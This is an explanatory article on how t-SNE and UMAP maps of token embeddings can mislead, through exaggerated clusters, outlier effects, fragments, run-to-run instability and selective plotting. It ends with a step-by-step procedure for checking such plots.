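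### Why t-SNE clusters look stronger than they are

t-SNE converts the distances $d_{ij}$ from point $i$ into weights that sum to one:

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{e^{-d_{ij}^2/2\sigma_i^2}}{\sum_{k\ne i} e^{-d_{ik}^2/2\sigma_i^2}} .$$

Adding the same constant $C$ to every squared distance multiplies the top and bottom of this fraction by $e^{-C/2\sigma_i^2}$, which cancels, so the weights and the map don't change. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) uses this property to show that you can't tell from a map how strong its clusters are.

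They measure strength with the silhouette score. If $a$ is a point's average distance to its own cluster and $b$ is its average distance to the nearest other cluster, the score is

$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)} .$$

The silhouette score is close to 1 for tight, distant clusters and 0 for no separation. If points are 1 apart within each of two clusters and 3 apart between them, the score is 0.67. Adding 1,000 to all the squared distances changes the two distances to 31.64 and 31.76 and lowers the score to 0.004, but t-SNE draws the same map.

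According to the theorem, any clustered dataset has impostors, which are datasets with arbitrarily weak clusters and exactly the same t-SNE maps. Bergam and colleagues built one for a real dataset of 2,638 cells. Each point's neighbours are in the same order in the impostor as in the original, so an analyst has to compare the distances themselves, not just the neighbour lists, to detect the difference.

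This property matters for embeddings because noise in many dimensions acts much like the constant $C$. Independent noise with standard deviation $s$ in each of $d$ coordinates adds about $2ds^2$ to every squared distance. t-SNE therefore filters out much of the noise, which makes it easier to see whether two groups of tokens differ at all, but harder to see how much they differ compared with the variation inside each group.

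Unrelated vectors in a high-dimensional space tend to be almost equally far apart. A second theorem shows that for such points, arbitrarily small changes to the distances are enough to produce any map that t-SNE can draw. In one demonstration, changes of about 1% to the squared distances between 200 points produced very different maps. The arrangement of unrelated tokens on a t-SNE map therefore shouldn't be interpreted.

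### Central points and distant outliers

One badly placed point can hide real clusters in a t-SNE plot. Bergam and colleagues sampled 400 points from two clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE separated them clearly. When they added a single point at the average of all the others, the two clusters disappeared from the t-SNE plot, while the PCA plot hardly changed.

In so many dimensions, the centre is closer to most points than they are to one another. If each coordinate has a standard deviation of 1, two points in the same cluster are about 63 apart, but each is only about 45 from its cluster's centre. The added point becomes the nearest neighbour of most of the data, and t-SNE gives it much of the weight that would otherwise keep each cluster's points together.

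The problem also arose with RoBERTa embeddings of 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics. Adding 220 points designed to have this effect halved the map's silhouette score. UMAP was less sensitive to a single such point, but several could change the shapes of its clusters considerably.

Vocabularies may already contain points like these. If a model's average token vector is short, a near-zero row is about $L$ away from every token of length $L$. Two tokens of that length are closer to each other than that only if their cosine similarity is above 0.5. Near-zero rows could therefore be the nearest neighbours of many tokens in an untied matrix. Bergam and colleagues did not test this, but leaving such rows out of a t-SNE map is an easy precaution.

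Distant outliers have the opposite problem, because t-SNE pulls them in. Each point receives at least $1/(2n)$ of the total attraction, however far away it is. Bergam and colleagues prove that on a map of many points, the gap between an outlier and the rest can't exceed about 3.3 times the diameter of the rest. In practice the gap rarely exceeded 0.2 times that diameter. In a sample of 5,050 financial records, 50 of them fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the frauds in with the others, while PCA kept most of the frauds separate. A histogram of vector lengths is better than a t-SNE map for finding glitch tokens.

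### The case for and against these maps

The dispute goes beyond adversarial examples. Tara Chari and Lior Pachter argued in 2023 that t-SNE and UMAP are unreliable for exploring data. Bergam and colleagues report that Chari and Pachter used single-cell genomics data to show that the maps are highly distorted and often misrepresent both neighbours and clusters.

Defenders say that the methods preserve clusters well enough to suggest hypotheses, and earlier work proved that t-SNE shows clusters when they are round and well separated. But t-SNE can also show clusters that aren't in the data, and it can miss clusters that don't meet the conditions of the proofs. Bergam and colleagues cite a 2021 study that found several clustered datasets whose structure t-SNE failed to show, even after reasonable tuning.

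Both sides could accept using t-SNE to guess which tokens form groups. It is a poor choice for finding rings and helices, since a 2018 study they cite concluded that t-SNE usually fails to reveal curved surfaces even when it shows clusters well.

### Jumps and fragments

PCA has a formula that places any vector on the page, but t-SNE and UMAP have none because they place all the dots together. Liu, Ma and Zhong (2025), in *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*, approximate one by freezing a finished map, adding a new vector and finding the best place for its dot. Moving the vector gradually from one cluster to another then shows whether the dot also moves gradually.

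In a t-SNE plot, a dot's position often jumps when its vector changes only slightly. Some jumps make overlapping clusters look separate, because dots for vectors in the overlap end up with one cluster or the other. Others break a smooth cloud into small, arbitrary pieces. Liu, Ma and Zhong found both when they ran t-SNE on 500 points from two overlapping clouds. The clouds were already two-dimensional, so the distortion didn't come from reducing the number of dimensions.

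The first kind also appeared in real data, where t-SNE placed photographs with ambiguous content inside well-separated clusters. It could likewise place an ambiguous token such as "May" among the months or among the verbs, with no sign that it belongs with both.

Liu, Ma and Zhong offer two scores for finding unreliable dots. The perturbation score measures how far a dot moves when its vector changes moderately, and helps find false separation. The singularity score measures sensitivity to a tiny change, and helps find fragments. Fragments become more common at low perplexity. They therefore suggest plotting the severity of fragmentation against perplexity and choosing a perplexity no lower than the bend in the curve.

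Their method assumes that adding or removing one point hardly affects the rest of the map. In their tests, removing a point from a dataset of 5,000 changed the map by only 3–4%. One point did destroy two clusters in the 400-point experiment, but it was placed at the centre on purpose. The assumption looks reasonable for ordinary data but doubtful for a vocabulary with near-zero rows at its centre.

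### Does repeating the run help?

Running UMAP or t-SNE several times checks for the effects of their random numbers but can miss a whole class of errors, as Nylund, Correll and Padilla (2026) show in *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles*. They ran UMAP with its default settings on 31 datasets, up to 1,000 times each, and aligned the maps to see how far the points moved.

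The results varied widely between datasets. For one dataset made of circles, the number of visible clusters changed from run to run. For a featureless three-dimensional cloud of random points, the median of 1,000 maps was almost identical to a single map. All the maps showed the same dense and sparse patches, which came from chance gaps in that one sample.

A new seed changes UMAP's random choices but not the sample or its gaps. Nylund and colleagues therefore also changed the data, by adding a little noise or leaving out some points, before taking the median position of each dot. Noise of 1% or 5% reduced the false patches without much effect on standard quality scores. Larger changes made local neighbourhoods less accurate but often improved the overall arrangement. For token embeddings, the equivalent is to rerun UMAP on random subsets of the vocabulary.

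Ning and colleagues had a different stability problem with UMAP maps comparing the outputs of LLaMA's attention and feed-forward sub-blocks. Outliers did not affect three of the six runs, moderately compressed the main cloud in two, and squeezed it into a small part of the picture in one. All six maps showed the separation between the two kinds of output, so this finding is robust.

Very long vectors did not cause the outliers, because the maps used cosine distance, which ignores length. Near-zero vectors can have meaningless directions, but they did not cause the outliers either, since the shortest vector had a length of 0.87 and the median was 5.73. Ning and colleagues examined 15 of their 64 passages by hand and found outliers in two. One had a single outlier, the full stop after the recipe heading "Russian Pancakes". The other had 137, nearly all of them vertical bars.

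On the map, the full stop lay on top of the vertical bars, although its cosine with one of them was only about 0.08, which means those two vectors point in almost unrelated directions. An analyst might have mistaken the overlap for a cluster of punctuation. Fitting UMAP to 500,000 activations instead of 100,000 made extreme outliers nearly certain, and a day of adjusting the settings didn't eliminate them.

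### Scores for the quality of a map

The simplest score asks how many of a token's $k$ nearest neighbours are still its neighbours on the map. If $N_i$ is the set of neighbours in the original space and $M_i$ the set on the map, the average overlap is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_i\cap M_i|}{k} .$$

If a map placed $n$ tokens at random, an average of $k/(n-1)$ of a token's $k$ nearest neighbours on the map would also be among its $k$ nearest in the original embedding space. For ten neighbours and the whole GPT-2 vocabulary, this is about 0.02%. An overlap of 30% would be far better than chance, but seven of every ten neighbours on the map would still not be among the token's ten nearest in the original space.

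The trustworthiness score falls when the map puts embeddings close together that are not neighbours in the original space, and the continuity score falls when it separates embeddings that are neighbours there. Trustworthiness matters more for claims about clusters. Stress compares all the distances in the map with the original ones, rather than only those between neighbours, so it suits claims about the overall arrangement.

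van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich (2025), in *Why Can't I See My Clusters?*, point out that such values are hard to interpret alone, and that some depend on the chosen number of neighbours. They are more useful for comparing maps of the same tokens. The scores also can't explain why an expected cluster is missing. It may be absent from the data, or the method may have failed to draw it.

To distinguish the two, van der Hoorn and colleagues examine the network of weighted links that t-SNE or UMAP builds before it places any dots. With labels for the expected clusters, the precision for token $i$ is

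$$\frac{\sum_{j\ \text{with the same label}} w_{ij}}{\sum_{j} w_{ij}} ,$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the weight of its link to token $j$. Recall reflects how many of the tokens with the same label it has links to. If both are low, the links don't contain the cluster and no placement of the dots can recover it. If both are high but the map shows no cluster, the fault lies in the placement.

Low precision can be misleading for small families of words. There are only six other days of the week, so if "Monday" has links of equal weight to 15 tokens, its precision can't exceed 40%, even if those six days are its nearest neighbours.

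### Which misreadings are common?

*A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (Cashman, Keller and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 71 papers from biology, chemistry, physics and business. In 46 of them, the researchers compared several clusters, and in 34 they gave meaning to the axes or regions of the plot. Only 5 discussed outliers.

Cashman and colleagues say that researchers commonly interpret the distance between clusters in maps that don't preserve such distances. Others labelled the axes of t-SNE and UMAP maps as if they had meaning, or divided a map into four quadrants and treated each as a group. These readings aren't always wrong, and Cashman and colleagues don't count how many were.

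Some researchers ran statistical tests on the reduced data. This uses the data twice, because the reduction has already reshaped the points being tested. Many also didn't report settings such as perplexity. Most probably used the software's defaults, but readers can't tell whether someone chose the settings that gave the best picture.

The review also criticises the use of PCA to find clusters, a task at which t-SNE and UMAP did better in earlier comparisons. PCA still suits questions about directions and curves in embeddings, because its axes and distances have a definite meaning and it keeps outliers visible. Cashman and colleagues excluded computer science, so their review can't show how often these mistakes occur in papers on language models.

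### Choosing tokens, colours and views

An analyst's choices before and after running the method can each create a pattern, starting with which tokens to include. A plot of 20 animals and 20 tools will probably show two groups, since nothing in the selection lies between them. Adding words for vehicles, body parts and food may fill the gap. The mix of tokens also affects PCA's axes, which will mostly describe differences between numbers if 900 of 1,000 tokens are numbers.

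Excluding awkward tokens has a similar effect. There are good reasons to leave "May" out of a plot of months, but a reader who doesn't know it was left out will think the ring is tidier than it is.

Colour is a second source of error because it encourages readers to see groups. If countries and animals separate on a map, the cause could be meaning, capitalisation or frequency, since country names begin with capital letters and may be more or less common than animal names. Recolouring the map by frequency, token length and capitalisation in turn takes a few minutes and can reveal a simpler explanation than meaning.

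The choice of view is the hardest plotting choice for readers to check. The smallest GPT-2 has 768 dimensions, which give 294,528 possible pairs of PCA components. Running t-SNE with five seeds, four perplexities and three sets of tokens produces 60 maps. If 5% of maps of meaningless data look striking, an analyst should expect three striking maps by chance. If a paper prints only the best one, readers can't tell from it that the other 59 exist.

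The number of tokens also affects how surprising a pattern is. Seven weekdays can be arranged around a ring in 360 orders, ignoring rotations and reflections, so a random arrangement has a 1 in 360 chance of matching the calendar. Searching fifteen pairs of components raises the chance of at least one match to about 4%. Twelve months have almost 20 million possible orders, so a ring of all twelve in calendar order is much stronger evidence.

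### A procedure for checking a plot

1. **Write down the claim and choose the tokens first.** Set aside some tokens at random for the final test. Choose the others by a rule that a reader could repeat, such as all single-token country names with a leading space.

2. **Inspect the vectors.** Draw a histogram of their lengths, find near-zero rows and duplicates, and compute the average cosine. Decide on centring and scaling before seeing a map.

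3. **Measure the pattern in all dimensions.** For clusters, compare distances within and between the groups. For a ring or curve, plot similarity against distance in the sequence. If the pattern is missing here, a map that shows it needs an explanation.

4. **Compare it with a suitable control.** For clusters, shuffle the labels 1,000 times and recompute the score. If $b$ of $m$ shuffles score at least as high as the real labels, the p-value is $(b+1)/(m+1)$. Shuffling is too weak a test for the shape of a curve, because any smooth sequence will beat it. Simulated random walks are the right comparison there.

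5. **Vary the map.** Use at least ten seeds, several perplexities or neighbour counts, and random subsets of the tokens. Keep every map, and count how many show the pattern.

6. **Score the neighbours.** Report the overlap or trustworthiness for the published map, next to the values for a PCA plot of the same tokens and for randomly placed dots. Look up the full neighbour lists of any tokens that the text discusses.

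7. **Test the tokens set aside.** PCA can place them on the existing axes, and UMAP can add new points to a finished map, as Ning and colleagues did. Standard t-SNE can't, so test the claim directly on the vectors, for example by checking whether a new country is closer to the other countries than to the animals.

8. **Publish the settings with the picture.** The caption should name the model and matrix, the number of tokens and any exclusions, the centring and scaling, and the share of variance or neighbour score. It should also give the number of maps drawn and how the authors chose the one on the page.
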